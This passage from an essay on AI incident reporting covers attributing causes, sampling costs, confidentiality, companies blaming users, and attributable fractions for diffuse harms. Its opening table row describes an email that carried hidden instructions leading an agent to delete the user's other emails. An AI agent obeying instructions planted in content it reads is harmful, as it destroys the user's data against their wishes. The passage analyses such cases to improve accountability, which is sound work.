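| An email contained hidden instructions to delete the others | Malicious misuse, and design if the agent should have ignored them | The emails it had read |

The user could supply the original instructions and perhaps the permissions. The rest would mostly have to come from the developer or the email provider. Ezell and colleagues found that public databases, including the AIID, do not collect activity logs, system details or tool information, so we cannot use them to choose between most of these rows.

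Several rows could be true at once. If the agent had too much access and the command also arrived late, either a narrower permission or a faster stop button might have saved the emails. A coder with only the news story would probably record an AI failure, which is correct but doesn't identify who was responsible for preventing it.

Probably none of the reporting laws would fill this gap. Lost emails are not a death, an injury or a disaster, and if the user stopped the agent in time, there was no harm. The EU's definition, unlike the AIID's, leaves out near misses.

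### Cost, secrecy and blame

Sampling would answer most of the most obvious objection to fuller reports, which is their cost. A company would have to assemble logs, version histories and permissions only for the cases researchers had drawn, instead of spending heavily on trivial complaints. Arnold and Llerena suggest that less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports, and that a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first.

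Confidentiality is a harder problem because logs contain private conversations and trade secrets. Companies also worry about lawsuits. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that people suing a company may use its honest account of a harm as evidence. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to start by collecting reports of security incidents, which are less contentious.

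His advice would distort the shares of harm attributed to design, deployment and misuse, though it may be realistic. Security incidents mostly involve attackers, so a government that began with them would record mainly malicious misuse. Protecting reports from use in court would encourage candour, but extending that protection to the underlying logs would deprive families like the Raines of evidence.

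Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found that few reporting systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies to account, because people are less willing to report when they may be fined. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. American aviation does this on a large scale, with eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of workers.

Companies also have an incentive to blame users. Tesla referred to "driver misuse" in its recall report, and OpenAI's lawyers listed five kinds of improper use in the Raine case. Developers will have the same incentive when they answer the European question about the "likely cause". SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company may sincerely believe that its customer was at fault.

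Reports would be more reliable if officials asked for facts that are hard to slant, such as how many other users had the same problem with that version, whether a safeguard detected it, and whether the company had considered a safer default. Independent coders could then assign the causes. CSET has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. That agency could also check a random sample of companies' own explanations.

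### Harms that never become events

All of these methods start from an incident, but some harms don't have one. A chatbot might make millions of people slightly lonelier, or a lender's new model might refuse slightly more people in certain postcodes. More detailed forms wouldn't help, because nobody in either group would have a specific incident to report.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with air pollution. Doctors almost never list it on death certificates, so researchers estimate how many deaths are attributable to it by comparing death rates between more and less polluted places, or before and after the air gets cleaner.

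The same approach would work for the lender. Suppose its old model refused 12,000 of 100,000 applicants, and its new one refuses 15,000 of another 100,000 with the same incomes and debts. The change of model then caused at least 3,000 of the new model's 15,000 refusals, or 20 per cent. This percentage is an attributable fraction for a design cause, although nobody could identify all 3,000 people from the totals, and most of them would never know. To calculate it, a regulator would need the lender's decisions from before and after the change, including the applications it accepted. No incident database would contain those records.
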